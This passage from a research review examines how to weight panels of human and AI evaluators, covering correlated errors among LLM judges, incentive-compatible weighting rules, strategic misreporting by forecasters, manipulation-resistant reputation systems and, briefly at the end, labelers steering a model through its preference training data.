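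Results outside the contribution-weighting studies are mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared equal weights with weights based on past performance for forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. In one set of results, performance weights improved a combination of computer models that predicted deaths, but not combinations that included human forecasts. The weights made little difference to predictions of cases. The results also depended on the method used to fill in missing forecasts. Budescu and Chen, however, cite comparisons in which Cooke's method from risk analysis, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, generally beat both equal weights and the best expert.

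Budescu and Chen's method avoids part of the estimation problem because most of its gain comes from excluding people, which requires less precision than setting exact weights. The large panels probably also helped, since wrongly dropping a few good forecasters hardly changes the mean when 220 people keep some weight. The same mistakes do more damage when only ten people remain, as in economics, or when a panel starts with only nine judges.

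*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* explains that when judges rely on the same information, weighting them equally overemphasises what they share and underuses what each knows privately. According to *getting more wisdom from the crowd*, a decision maker who knows how the judges' errors depend on each other can choose better weights. Panels of AI judges are a hard test of this idea.

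### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Kohli's nine judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other developers. Each judged 1,000 items from each of four data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two chatbot answers.

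Kohli recorded every answer as right or wrong and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlated. On MNLI the average correlation r was 0.39. For n judges, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which comes to 2.18 for this panel. Five judges would already provide 1.96, and no number of additional judges with the same average correlation could raise the figure above 2.6. By Kohli's estimate, ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent ones.

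All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Giving the judges different instructions hardly changed the effective number of judges, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. "Weights for shared errors" means weights that Kohli chose to offset the correlations between judges.

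| Data set | Equal votes | Weights from accuracy | Weights for shared errors | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Weighting by accuracy did almost nothing because the judges were similarly accurate. On MNLI, the best judge was right 71.8% of the time and the worst 64.4%. With weights proportional to accuracy, the four best judges could not outvote the five worst, so the weights could only break ties. Weights that accounted for shared errors had larger effects, but they helped on RewardBench and hurt on AlphaNLI.

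The best single judge clearly beat the equal vote on three of the four data sets. However, an organiser needs known answers to find that judge, and choosing the best of nine on the same items used for the comparison slightly overstates its performance. Relying on one judge also means that no other judge can correct its quirks.

### What shared mistakes do to contributions

Kohli did not test contribution weights, but did measure how the panel's accuracy changed when each judge was removed. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised accuracy. Only three judges had positive contributions. The panel got five fewer items right without Qwen3-32B, three fewer without Llama 4 Maverick, and one fewer without Llama 4 Scout. Budescu and Chen's rule would give these judges weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Qwen would hold more than half the weight, so it would decide every item alone. The panel would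 then be right 71.8% of the time, slightly less often than with equal votes.

The judges' contributions also differ from their own accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the third most accurate judge, but the panel did 0.9 points better without it. Llama 4 Scout ranked sixth in accuracy and still contributed, probably because its errors were the least like the others'. Contribution weighting should detect these differences, but they are small. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the largest change, raising the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). Removing any judge also leaves an even number of judges, which makes ties more common and adds some noise.

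Shared mistakes make contributions hard to measure because removing one judge usually cannot change the verdict. On 341 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were right or all nine were wrong, so those items contain no information about who contributes. In an extreme case, six of the nine judges might always vote alike and so decide every item, even if they are usually wrong. Removing any one judge would leave every verdict the same, so everyone's contribution would be zero and the rule would have nobody to give weight to.

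Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes avoids this problem because every report that differs from the mean moves the mean. But credit for dissent grows with the panel's error, so a few items that most judges get wrong can dominate the record of a judge who happened to disagree. An organiser then needs more items to tell insight from luck.

Measuring the contribution of similar judges as a group would show the damage they do together, but the organiser has to know which judges to group. Sorting them by developer is not a reliable way to do this. The three most strongly correlated pairs on MNLI each combined models from different developers, and the strongest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93.

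### Weights that change from item to item

A fixed weight doesn't account for a judge being better on some items than on others. In their fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues addressed this by sending the hard cases to people. They ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer. If confidence was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the human raters' majority verdict.

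This rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, although the AI was better overall. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. With one vote for the AI and one for the human majority, fixed weights could not have produced this gain, because the vote with more weight would have decided every sentence.

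When Jain and colleagues also showed the raters search results and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. After more practice, the raters did better without help, and the same material no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The raters' skill changed within one research project, so an organiser would need to keep checking whom to trust with which items. Jain and colleagues also set the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain from routing would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

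Like Shin and Sala's method, other recent panels weight AI judges by something other than their record. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had one model play five users who rated screenshots of AI-generated interfaces. They gave more weight to users with relevant expertise and to those resembling the interface's intended audience. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.922 with human ratings, compared with 0.891 when Wu and colleagues removed both the weights and a discussion between the simulated users. They removed the two together, so the weights' separate effect is unknown.

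Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested weights separately. They had the AI agents in a failed system vote on which component caused the failure. They gave more weight to votes that closely matched the agent's own place in the system, because they assumed agents know their own part best. In a trading system with 15 components, an agent that blamed only itself had a weight of 0.75, and one that blamed only another component had a weight of 0.68. Replacing these with equal weights changed no verdict in any test. The weights were too similar to reverse anything but a near tie, so the result does not rule out a benefit from more uneven weights based on past contributions.

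Accuracy depended much more on what the agents saw before voting. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the trading system, the panel was right 85.3% of the time when each agent wrote its own report and then voted. When the agents first read each other's reports, accuracy fell to 36.3%, because many of them added a conspicuous but harmless fault to their votes. Independent voting beat a single AI evaluator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the margin was statistically significant in eight. All the agents on a panel ran on the same model, so their advantage may have come from seeing different parts of the record. In the trading system and a medical one, however, independent reports and votes used 5 to 23 times as much text as the single evaluator.

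## Can a single evaluator gain weight by misreporting?

A single evaluator can usually gain weight by misreporting if the weights are based on contribution. An evaluator who disagrees with the rest of the panel can expect a higher contribution from exaggerating the disagreement than from reporting honestly. Theorists have found rules under which evaluators do best by reporting honestly, but those rules weight evaluators by accuracy, not contribution. These findings apply to an evaluator who acts alone and wants weight, not to one who works with others or wants a particular verdict.

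### Why a contribution score rewards exaggeration

The following calculation does not come from the literature, but it needs only Budescu and Chen's formula. Suppose n evaluators judge a yes-or-no item. One of them, Ada, believes that the probability of "yes" is b and reports p. Let m now be the mean of the other n − 1 reports. The mean of all n reports is then

a = [(n − 1)m + p] / n.

Ada's contribution is the score of a minus the score of m. Its expected value, given Ada's belief, is

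100 × [(m − b)² − (a − b)²].

Ada cannot change m, and (a − b)² is smallest when a equals b. Ada therefore does best by moving the whole panel's mean to b, which takes a report of

p = nb − (n − 1)m = b + (n − 1)(b − m).

The best report is 0 if this value is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The quadratic score is still a proper scoring rule, but Budescu and Chen apply it to the panel's probability. Ada gains when that probability matches Ada's belief, and can move it only by changing one of the n reports.

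Suppose Ada is on a panel of four. She believes 0.6, and the other three average 0.5. If she reports honestly, the mean moves to 0.525 and she earns 0.44 points on average. If she reports 0.9, the mean moves to 0.6 and she earns 1.00 points on average.

| Panel size | Expected contribution from reporting 0.6 | Best report | Expected contribution from the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
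| 4 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 |

These numbers are small on a scale of 100, but an evaluator's weight depends on how large their contribution is relative to the others'. Exaggerating can more than double Ada's expected contribution in a panel of four and multiply it by almost five in a panel of a hundred.

The other evaluators can do the same calculation. Suppose two members of a panel of four believe 0.4 and two believe 0.6, and nobody changes their mind. If everyone starts out honest, the best report is exactly 1 for someone who believes 0.6 and exactly 0 for someone who believes 0.4. Once the reports are 0, 0, 1 and 1, a mild disagreement looks like a total one, and nobody can gain by moving back. Both sides would report even more extreme numbers if the scale allowed it.

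In this example the mean stays at 0.5, but it can also shift. If three evaluators believe 0.6 and one believes 0.4, the honest mean is 0.55. With strategic reports, the only mean at which no evaluator wants to change their report is 0.6, so the evaluator who disagrees no longer affects it.

Exaggeration does not always make the aggregate worse. If Ada is right, reporting 0.9 brings the panel closer to the truth. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a theoretical model in which forecasters have some shared and some private information, and a plain average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. This is probably because honest forecasts all repeat the shared information, while exaggerated ones emphasise what each forecaster knows privately. But exaggeration makes weights harder to set, because someone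 who believes 0.6 and someone who believes 0.95 may both report 1, and the organiser can't tell which of them knows more.

To gain by exaggerating, Ada needs a good guess at the expected mean of the others' reports, but doesn't need to predict each one. If Ada's belief is 0.6 and the panel has four members, reporting 0.9 beats honesty whenever the others average less than 0.55. If they average 0.7, Ada can expect to lose 1.25 points by reporting 0.9, but to gain 0.44 by reporting honestly. Hiding the reports until everyone has answered therefore makes exaggeration riskier. It gives less protection on a panel of publicly available AI models, since anyone can run the same models and see what they tend to answer.

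The calculation also takes beliefs as fixed. In practice, someone who believes 0.6 and learns that two colleagues believe 0.4 may treat that as evidence and move towards 0.5. If all four ended up at 0.5, none of them could gain by exaggerating.

Budescu and Chen's cut-off at zero adds another distortion. An evaluator whose average contribution is already well below zero has no weight to lose by making wild reports, and might gain some by luck.

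One way to remove the incentive is to give credit in sequence, as in the prediction markets described earlier. Each participant's report replaces the market's probability instead of being averaged into it, so someone who wants the market to show b enters b, at least if they report only once.

### Weights that change after every item

Many weighting rules avoid this problem by using each evaluator's own loss instead of their contribution. A standard rule, multiplicative weights, starts all evaluators with the same weight. After each item, it multiplies each evaluator's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the evaluator's loss, between 0 and 1, and η is a learning rate that sets how fast weights change.

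Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that an evaluator cannot expect to gain by misreporting under this rule if the loss is the squared error and evaluators care about their raw weight. Expected weight falls linearly as expected loss rises, so an evaluator maximises it by minimising expected loss, which requires an honest report.

With absolute error, the part of the expected weight that depends on the report p is proportional to (2b − 1)p, where b is the evaluator's belief. This is a straight line in p, so the best report is 1 if b is above one half and 0 if it is below. That is why the expert in their example who believed 49% reported 0. According to Roughgarden and Schrijvers, FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error in 2017.

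They also calculated how much this can increase the loss of an organiser who has to answer yes or no on each item. In the long run, the standard rule's total absolute loss is at most about twice the best expert's if experts are honest, but it can be four times the best expert's if they are self-interested. Their best rule that keeps experts honest reduces this to at most 3.4 times. Under mild technical conditions, no rule, even one that picks answers at random, can make the average regret shrink to zero when self-interested experts face absolute loss. An organiser who can choose the loss should therefore use squared error.

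Squared error is not enough to ensure honest reports if evaluators care about their share of the total weight. Freeman and colleagues argue that evaluators should care about their share, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. The organiser calculates each share by dividing the evaluator's weight by the total. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) explain in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that the total depends on the outcome, which skews the incentive to report honestly.

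In Freeman and colleagues' example, one expert believes an event has probability 0.5 and all the others report 0. With four experts and η = 0.25, the other three each lose a quarter of their weight if the event occurs, and the total falls from 4 to about 3.2. If it doesn't occur, they lose nothing and the total stays above 3.9. A given amount of weight is a larger share of a smaller total, so the expert gains more from being accurate when the event occurs. The expert's best report is therefore about 0.53, but this raises their expected share of the weight only from 26.61% to 26.62%.

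Freeman and colleagues remove even this incentive with a rule they call the Weighted-Score Update. If πᵢ is evaluator i's current share, the next share is

πᵢ × [1 − η(ℓᵢ − L)],

where L is the average loss on the panel, with each evaluator's loss weighted by their share. Evaluators who do better than L gain share, and the others lose it. The gains and losses cancel exactly, so the shares still add up to 1 and nobody has to divide by a total.

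An evaluator's own loss also affects L, but this doesn't create an incentive to misreport. If we collect the terms, the evaluator's next share equals a term the evaluator can't influence minus ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)ℓᵢ. A lower expected loss therefore always means a higher expected share, and with squared error, an honest report gives the lowest expected loss.

The rule comes from betting schemes in which people stake money on their forecasts and the more accurate take money from the less accurate. Here each evaluator stakes a fraction η of their share. If they staked everything, a good evaluator could lose most of their weight after one bad forecast and might take a long time to recover it.

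In the earlier example, four evaluators reported 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for an event that occurred. If they start with equal shares and η = 0.25, their new shares are 25.9%, 25.4%, 25.0% and 23.7%, whereas contribution weights based on that one event gave 85% to the first evaluator and nothing to the last two.

Freeman and colleagues prove that regret over T items with n evaluators is at most 2√(T ln n) if η = √(ln n / T). For a panel of four, the worst case is therefore 7.4 points per item on the 100-point scale after 1,000 items, and 2.4 points after 10,000.

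In Freeman and colleagues' tests on FiveThirtyEight data, the Weighted-Score Update did about as well as multiplicative weights. Hedge, a related rule that multiplies weights by e^(−ηℓ) and does not guarantee honest reporting, had lower regret than both. The researchers gave every rule the same reports, so the tests measure how much performance the organiser loses by using a rule that guarantees honest reporting, but not how much the organiser gains if that rule makes people more honest.

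The Weighted-Score Update, like other weighting methods based on accuracy, does not account for duplication. Replacing the losses in its formula with contributions would not fix this, because evaluators would again want to exaggerate.

Some organisers save money by asking only one evaluator about each item, chosen at random according to the shares, so they don't learn how the others would have done. Freeman and colleagues' honest rule for this case has regret that grows with T^(2/3), where T is the number of items, and Mortazavi and colleagues prove that this rule cannot do better in the worst case. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that a small correction to the rule brings the growth close to √T, which is about the best possible even with honest evaluators. Ignoring constants and the number of evaluators, regret after 10,000 items would be 100 instead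 of 464. Their rules also make an evaluator's next share a linear function of that evaluator's own loss and protect only against evaluators who look one round ahead.

### Evaluators who plan ahead

An evaluator who wants more weight later may misreport now, even if this slightly lowers its expected weight in the short term. Freeman and colleagues show that this can happen under their own rule. In their example, two experts forecast two events. The first expert believes the probabilities are 0.7 and then 0.6, while the second reports 0.4 and then 0. The first expert expects to gain share on the second event, and the gain is largest if the two start that event with nearly equal shares. The first expert therefore benefits from taking slightly less risk on the first event by reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7. Even with a high learning rate of 0.5, this raises the expert's expected final share by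 only about one part in a million. Freeman and colleagues found no example with a large gain, but they did not prove that none exists.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) show in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that this kind of misreporting has a limit under the rule that multiplies weights by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is squared error. If η is below 0.25, any report more than 4η away from the evaluator's belief is a mistake, because some other report would give the evaluator a better chance of future influence whatever everyone else reported. This holds regardless of how much the evaluator values influence in each future round.

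A slow learning rate therefore limits misreporting, because no single item can change the weights much, but the organiser also takes longer to find the good evaluators. For a panel of four and 1,000 items, Frongillo and colleagues' choice of η is about 0.012, which keeps reports within 0.05 of beliefs. Their bound on regret, measured against the best evaluator's true beliefs, is 2√(10T ln n). That is about 24 points per item after 1,000 items and 7 after 10,000, so the guarantee is useful only for very long records.

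The incentive to misreport is much stronger when the organiser picks the evaluator with the best total score. Witkowski and colleagues consider two forecasters who believe that an event has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not occur, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting something above 0.9, the same forecaster would win if the event occurs, which they think has an 80% chance. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which three forecasters report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for an event with a true probability of 0.5, and the forecaster who reports 0.5 cannot win.

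Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot make honest reporting strictly better than every false report. Such a contest has only finitely many ways to match outcomes to winners, but a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth.

Their solution is to hold a lottery for each event. Each forecaster wins a point with probability

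(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others),

where scores run from 0 to 1. The forecaster with the most points at the end wins. A better score raises a forecaster's own chance and lowers everyone else's equally, so honesty is the best policy as long as forecasters treat the events as unrelated.

The lotteries add a lot of luck. In a contest with 100 people, a perfect forecaster among 99 very bad ones wins only 2% of the points on average, compared with just under 1% for each of the others.

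Suppose an organiser wants a 90% chance of picking, from a field of 100, someone whose average squared error is within 0.01 of the best. If all the forecasters are honest, about 140,000 events are enough to do this by total score, according to Frongillo and colleagues' formulas. If they are strategic, 15 million are enough under the e^(−ηℓ) rule and 41 million under the lotteries. Relaxing the target from 0.01 to 0.1 divides all three numbers by 100. They are upper bounds, so fewer events may be enough, but few panels judge anywhere near that many items.

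Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, adapted the lotteries to weights that change over time. Before each new item, their rule picks an evaluator at random for each past item and gives them a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is that evaluator's loss on the item. It then follows the evaluator with the fewest penalty points. Evaluators can improve their chances of being followed only by lowering their expected loss, so reporting honestly is their best strategy for any future round they care about.

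Average regret still shrinks to zero over time, but more slowly than with honest evaluators. The bound on total regret grows with √(Tn), ignoring a logarithmic factor, compared with √(T ln n) in the ordinary setting. For 100 evaluators, the bound is nearly five times as large, even before including the logarithmic factor. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that any rule that fully removes the incentive to misreport must have a similar increase in regret.

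The proof also assumes that evaluators see no connection between rounds, which is often unrealistic. Suppose Ben doesn't know how good Ada is. If Ada does badly on the first item, she is probably a weak evaluator, and Ben has a real chance of overtaking her later. If she does well, he may have little chance. Ben should therefore shade his first report towards the outcome Ada thinks unlikely, so that he does well if she is wrong. Komiyama and colleagues use a similar example to show that their guarantee fails without this assumption.

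### Do forecasters shade their reports in practice?

At least one forecaster has described misreporting to gain an advantage. The data science website Kaggle runs a yearly contest to predict American college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues quote an interview with the 2017 winner, who modelled both the games and what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that won prizes. This is clear evidence of strategic forecasting, but it comes from one person in a contest that rewarded it heavily.

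Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied a much larger group on Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events and earn reputation points for accuracy. They considered impatience as a motive for misreporting. Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves, and some questions can resolve early in only one direction. If the question is whether a president will resign this year, "yes" can be confirmed any day, but "no" only at the end of December.

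Their theory uses a player who leads a best-of-three series by one game to nil. The player can win the series in the second game but can lose it only in the third. If the games are even, the player has a 75% chance of winning the series, including a 50% chance of winning it early. A forecaster who values a reward after the second game 10% more than one after the third does best by reporting

(0.75 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 76.2%.

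Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. They looked at 202 active forecasters who had answered many of both kinds. When these forecasters gave a probability of 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on the others. On questions that could resolve early, the average forecast for events with a 70% chance of occurring was 79%. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers across the two kinds of question and adjusted for topic.

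Impatience may not explain the whole gap. In the two-date model, someone would have to value early points at least 60% more than late ones to turn 70% into 79%, yet half of the forecasts covered less than four months. Forecasters may also sincerely expect change sooner than it comes. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that such a bias could look the same, but they consider it unlikely because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. That result rules out a general habit of giving high answers, but a sincere belief that change will come too soon would produce the same reversal.

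The forecasters in the study were earning reputation points, so it doesn't show that anyone misreports to gain weight in an aggregate. The same incentive could still arise on a weighted panel, because contribution weights can change as soon as an event resolves. An evaluator who wants weight soon therefore has a reason to overstate the probability of any event that could happen early. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to score every forecast on a date fixed in advance, even if the answer is known sooner. The organiser of a weighted panel would then have to wait longer before using early answers to judge the evaluators.

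## What can an evaluator do who cares about the verdict?

An evaluator who wants a particular verdict can judge honestly on many items, gain weight, and then misreport on the one that matters to them. Rules that reward honesty with weight do not stop this, because such an evaluator is willing to give up weight to get the verdict. An organiser can limit the total harm one evaluator can do, but under the best-known limit, good work on minor items can offset a serious lie. When the reports are used to train an AI model, an evaluator may be able to steer the model without gaining weight first, and ruling this out completely can have serious drawbacks.

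### Building up weight and spending it

Suppose Ada and three colleagues review a chatbot's answers to tax questions, and one answer recommends a tax scheme that Ada sells. The organiser uses multiplicative weights with squared error, so Ada cannot raise her expected weight by misreporting. Hao and Duan proposed this rule in 2024 for people who label training data. For N evaluators and T items, they set the learning rate to

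α = (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T),

which is about 0.035 for four evaluators and 1,000 items.

Ada, an evaluator, reports 0.8 for every correct answer and 0.2 for every incorrect one, while her colleagues always report 0.5. After 300 items, she holds 75% of the weight. The next answer, the one about her scheme, is incorrect.

| | Ada reports 0.2 | Ada reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's probability that the answer is correct | 0.27 | 0.88 |
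| Ada's share of the weight afterwards | 75.6% | 75.0% |

The lie reverses the verdict and lowers Ada's share of the weight by about half a percentage point. Four honest reports restore her previous share. If she lied about every item from then on, she would still hold more than half the weight after 41 lies.

Lying is cheap partly because the penalty for a small misreport is tiny. Suppose Ada believes b, holds a share W of the weight, values all her weight at u, and would pay v to move the panel's probability from 0 to 1. A report of p gains her vWp and costs her αu(p − b)² in expected weight. Her best report is therefore

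p = b + vW / (2αu),

or 1 if that is smaller. Any interest in the verdict moves her report away from her belief, and the more weight she has, the further it moves. In the example, she would report 1 if the verdict were worth only 7.5% as much to her as all her weight. An evaluator who plans to leave the panel puts no value on future weight and has nothing to lose.

A slow learning rate restrains evaluators who want weight, but by the same formula, those who want a particular verdict lose less weight by lying. At the rate of 0.012 that Frongillo and colleagues choose for four evaluators and 1,000 items, the worst possible lie reduces the liar's weight by about 1.2%.

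Another reason contribution weights can penalize a lie too lightly is that Budescu and Chen measure each evaluator's contribution to the panel's plain mean, but the verdict is a weighted mean, in which a trusted evaluator counts for more. Suppose Ada sits on a panel of ten and holds half the weight. The other nine give an incorrect answer a probability of 0.3, and Ada reports 1. The plain mean rises only from 0.3 to 0.37, so Ada's contribution is −4.7 points. The weighted mean rises to 0.65, which lowers the panel's score by 33 points. If Ada's contribution had averaged +1 over the previous 100 items, her average contribution would fall only to +0.94.

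Hao and Duan (2026) explain that their proof of honest reporting is hard to extend to evaluators with goals other than total weight because a report affects both the current outcome and the evaluator's later weight, a double effect that Ada exploits.

### Charging evaluators for the harm they do

Recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on other people's ratings, have long had this problem. On the news site Digg, for example, a side market arose in which people paid users to rate articles highly. Resnick and Sami (2008) mention this case in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* and describe a defence called the Influence Limiter.

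1. Reports on an item arrive one at a time. The organiser keeps a current prediction and records how each report changes it.
2. When the right answer becomes known, the organiser calculates how much each report reduced or increased the prediction's error at the moment it arrived. A reduction adds to the evaluator's credit, and an increase subtracts from it.
3. On the next item, the organiser restricts the evaluator's influence so that the most harm they could do is no more than their accumulated credit plus a small allowance, c/n. Here n is the number of fake identities the organiser wants to withstand, and c is the total damage the organiser will accept from them.

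A simple way to enforce the limit is to let a report move the prediction only part of the way towards it. On the 100-point quadratic score, moving the prediction a fraction f of the way can never worsen the score by more than 100f points. An evaluator with 5 points of credit, including the allowance, can therefore move the prediction 5% of the way.

Suppose the organiser accepts 100 points of damage, equivalent to one completely wrong verdict, from 100 identities. Each newcomer starts with an allowance of 1 point. The prediction stands at 0.5, Ada reports 0.9, and the answer is correct. Her report moves the prediction 1% of the way to 0.9, to 0.504, and earns her 0.4 points. If the same thing happens on every item, her credit at first grows by almost 40% per item. She has 5 points after five items, 27 after ten and 106 after fifteen, when her reports begin to count in full.

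Suppose Ada now moves the prediction for an incorrect answer from 0.2 to 1. The panel loses 96 points as a result, and Ada's credit falls by the same amount, to 10 points. She can then move the next prediction only a tenth of the way, and she needs eight more good reports to regain full influence. She loses much more than she would under multiplicative weights because her loss equals the harm she did.

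Each identity's total harm can exceed its total help by at most c/n, so n identities can do at most c of net damage. Resnick and Sami prove that this bound holds for any number or proportion of honest raters, under mild technical assumptions about the attack. They also show that evaluators who want as much influence as possible should rate honestly. Like a prediction market, the limiter measures each report against the prediction it changes, which avoids the incentive to exaggerate that contribution scores create.

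The drawback is that the organiser largely ignores newcomers, including honest ones. The total information lost from each honest rater is at most of the order of log(n/c). The loss is logarithmic because each good report raises a rater's credit by a percentage. To withstand ten times as many identities, the organiser would give Ada a tenth of the starting allowance, and she would need only about seven more good reports to reach full influence.

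In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of log(n/c) from every honest rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random, because some will look like experts for a while. If 100 people guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, about three will get the first five right. An organiser needs seven questions before expecting fewer than one perfect record among 100 guessers, and 14 for 10,000 guessers. If attackers could create unlimited identities, the organiser would have to ignore everyone, which matters for the duplicate accounts in the next section.

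### When one item matters more than the others

The Influence Limiter adds up harm and help over all items, so 96 points lost on one item cancel out 96 points gained on others. Once Ada has full influence, she gains 24 points each time she correctly moves a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, so four such reports offset the lie about her scheme. If those four reports were about minor filing details and the lie persuades people to invest their savings, the organiser loses more from the lie than the four reports were worth.

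Resnick and Sami argue that attackers have no incentive to attack when damage is limited. This is plausible for someone who wants to make the recommendations worse in general, but it doesn't hold for Ada, who wants one verdict and can get it in full. The guarantee still forces her to do useful work first, and it ensures that the organiser's total error is at most slightly higher than if she had never joined.

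An organiser could adapt the limiter by multiplying the error on each item by its stakes. If the answer about Ada's scheme counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, a report on it can do up to 10,000 points of harm, so Ada, with 106 points of credit, can move the prediction only 1% of the way. She would need more than 400 further good reports on ordinary items to have full influence. But this also restricts Ada if she is honest, and experts' knowledge is often most useful on serious items. The organiser must also know the stakes before the reports arrive. If Ada knows better than the organiser which answers people will act on, she can lie where the assigned stakes are too low.

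A fixed limit for every item is simpler. Resnick and Sami compare their method with a voting rule by Wagman and Conitzer that limits how much each participant can change the distribution of outcomes in any one vote. On a weighted panel, the organiser could cap everyone's share of the weight. Capping Ada's share at 40% in the four-person example would mean her lie moved the panel's probability to 0.7 instead of 0.88. If she reported honestly, however, the probability would be 0.38 instead of 0.27, so the panel would reject the bad answer less firmly. Resnick and Sami avoid fixed limits because they waste information from good evaluators.

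An evaluator can also exploit delays in checking answers. Suppose Ada has enough credit for one serious lie, and the organiser learns the right answers a month later. Unless the organiser sets aside credit as soon as a report arrives, Ada can use the same credit to lie about every answer that month. She loses no credit for lying about an item that nobody ever checks, which is one reason to mix in audit items that evaluators cannot recognise.

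The limiter also counts only a report's immediate effect. Suppose Ada moves the prediction for an incorrect answer from 0.5 to 0.6, and her colleagues take this as evidence and move it to 0.9. Ada's report made the prediction worse by 11 points, and her colleagues' reports made it worse by another 45. The limiter counts only the 11 points against Ada. Traders in a prediction market can in principle mislead others this way, but it is difficult. Resnick and Sami consider the danger greater in recommender systems, where the algorithm that combines the ratings is often well known, so an attacker can predict how it will respond. They left a measure of these later effects to future work.

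### Trust between people who rarely meet

The Influence Limiter works best when the same evaluators judge many items for the same organiser. On a large website, two users may never deal with each other twice. Christiano (2014) designs a protocol for this harder case in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. In each round, two users meet and decide whether to interact. If they do, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only their own payoff. One of the two can also be a film or a restaurant, so the protocol can help users decide what to try.

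The protocol stores a probability that each pair should interact. These probabilities all start at 1, so newcomers begin with full trust, whereas the Influence Limiter gives them almost none. After each interaction, a learning algorithm strengthens some connections and cuts others. It can use a long chain of other people's experiences to learn about a pair who have never met.

Christiano compares the total payoff of any group of honest users with what they would have earned by dealing only with each other. With N users, T rounds and a maximum payoff of ρ per round, the shortfall is at most of the order of ρ∛(NT²), whatever the dishonest users do. If users average k = T/N rounds each, that is ρk^(2/3) per user. Ignoring constants, k = 1,000 gives 100ρ per user, or a tenth of the maximum payoff per round. The guarantee holds for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes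 can use the same system, and nobody has to decide whose taste is correct.

Christiano's guarantee against each dishonest user is weaker than the Influence Limiter's. The limiter restricts net damage to c/n per identity however many items there are, while Christiano's bound grows with the number of rounds. Some growth is unavoidable in this setting. Christiano proves that, in the worst case, honest users must lose on the order of ρ√k per dishonest user before they have enough evidence to identify the dishonest users.

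This guarantee also concerns a total, so a user can still build up trust and then exploit it. Someone who helps others for a year and then cheats them may leave the honest group no worse off overall. A single very harmful act is a particular problem because the bound is proportional to ρ, the largest possible payoff. If one interaction could do 100 times the usual harm, the whole bound becomes 100 times as large. Christiano gives the example of a user who physically assaults another, and leaves open how to get a better bound when there is such strong evidence of dishonesty.

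Honest users also have a reason to lie slightly under this protocol. Each user reports their payoff and is charged more if they gained more, so they can reduce the charge by understating their gain. Christiano shows that no protocol can fully achieve the desired guarantee while making honesty everyone's best policy. Christiano also calls the design far from practical. With plausible numbers, the bounds require tens of thousands of interactions per user, though Christiano suggests that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds.

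### Steering a model through its training labels

An evaluator whose reports train a model can influence its behaviour on questions that nobody on the panel saw. Kleine Buening and colleagues study labelers who care only about how the finished model behaves. In their theory, a model's behaviour has several measurable features, and each labeler gives every feature a positive or negative weight. The developer estimates these weights from the labelers' choices between pairs of answers and trains the model to maximise the labelers' average satisfaction.

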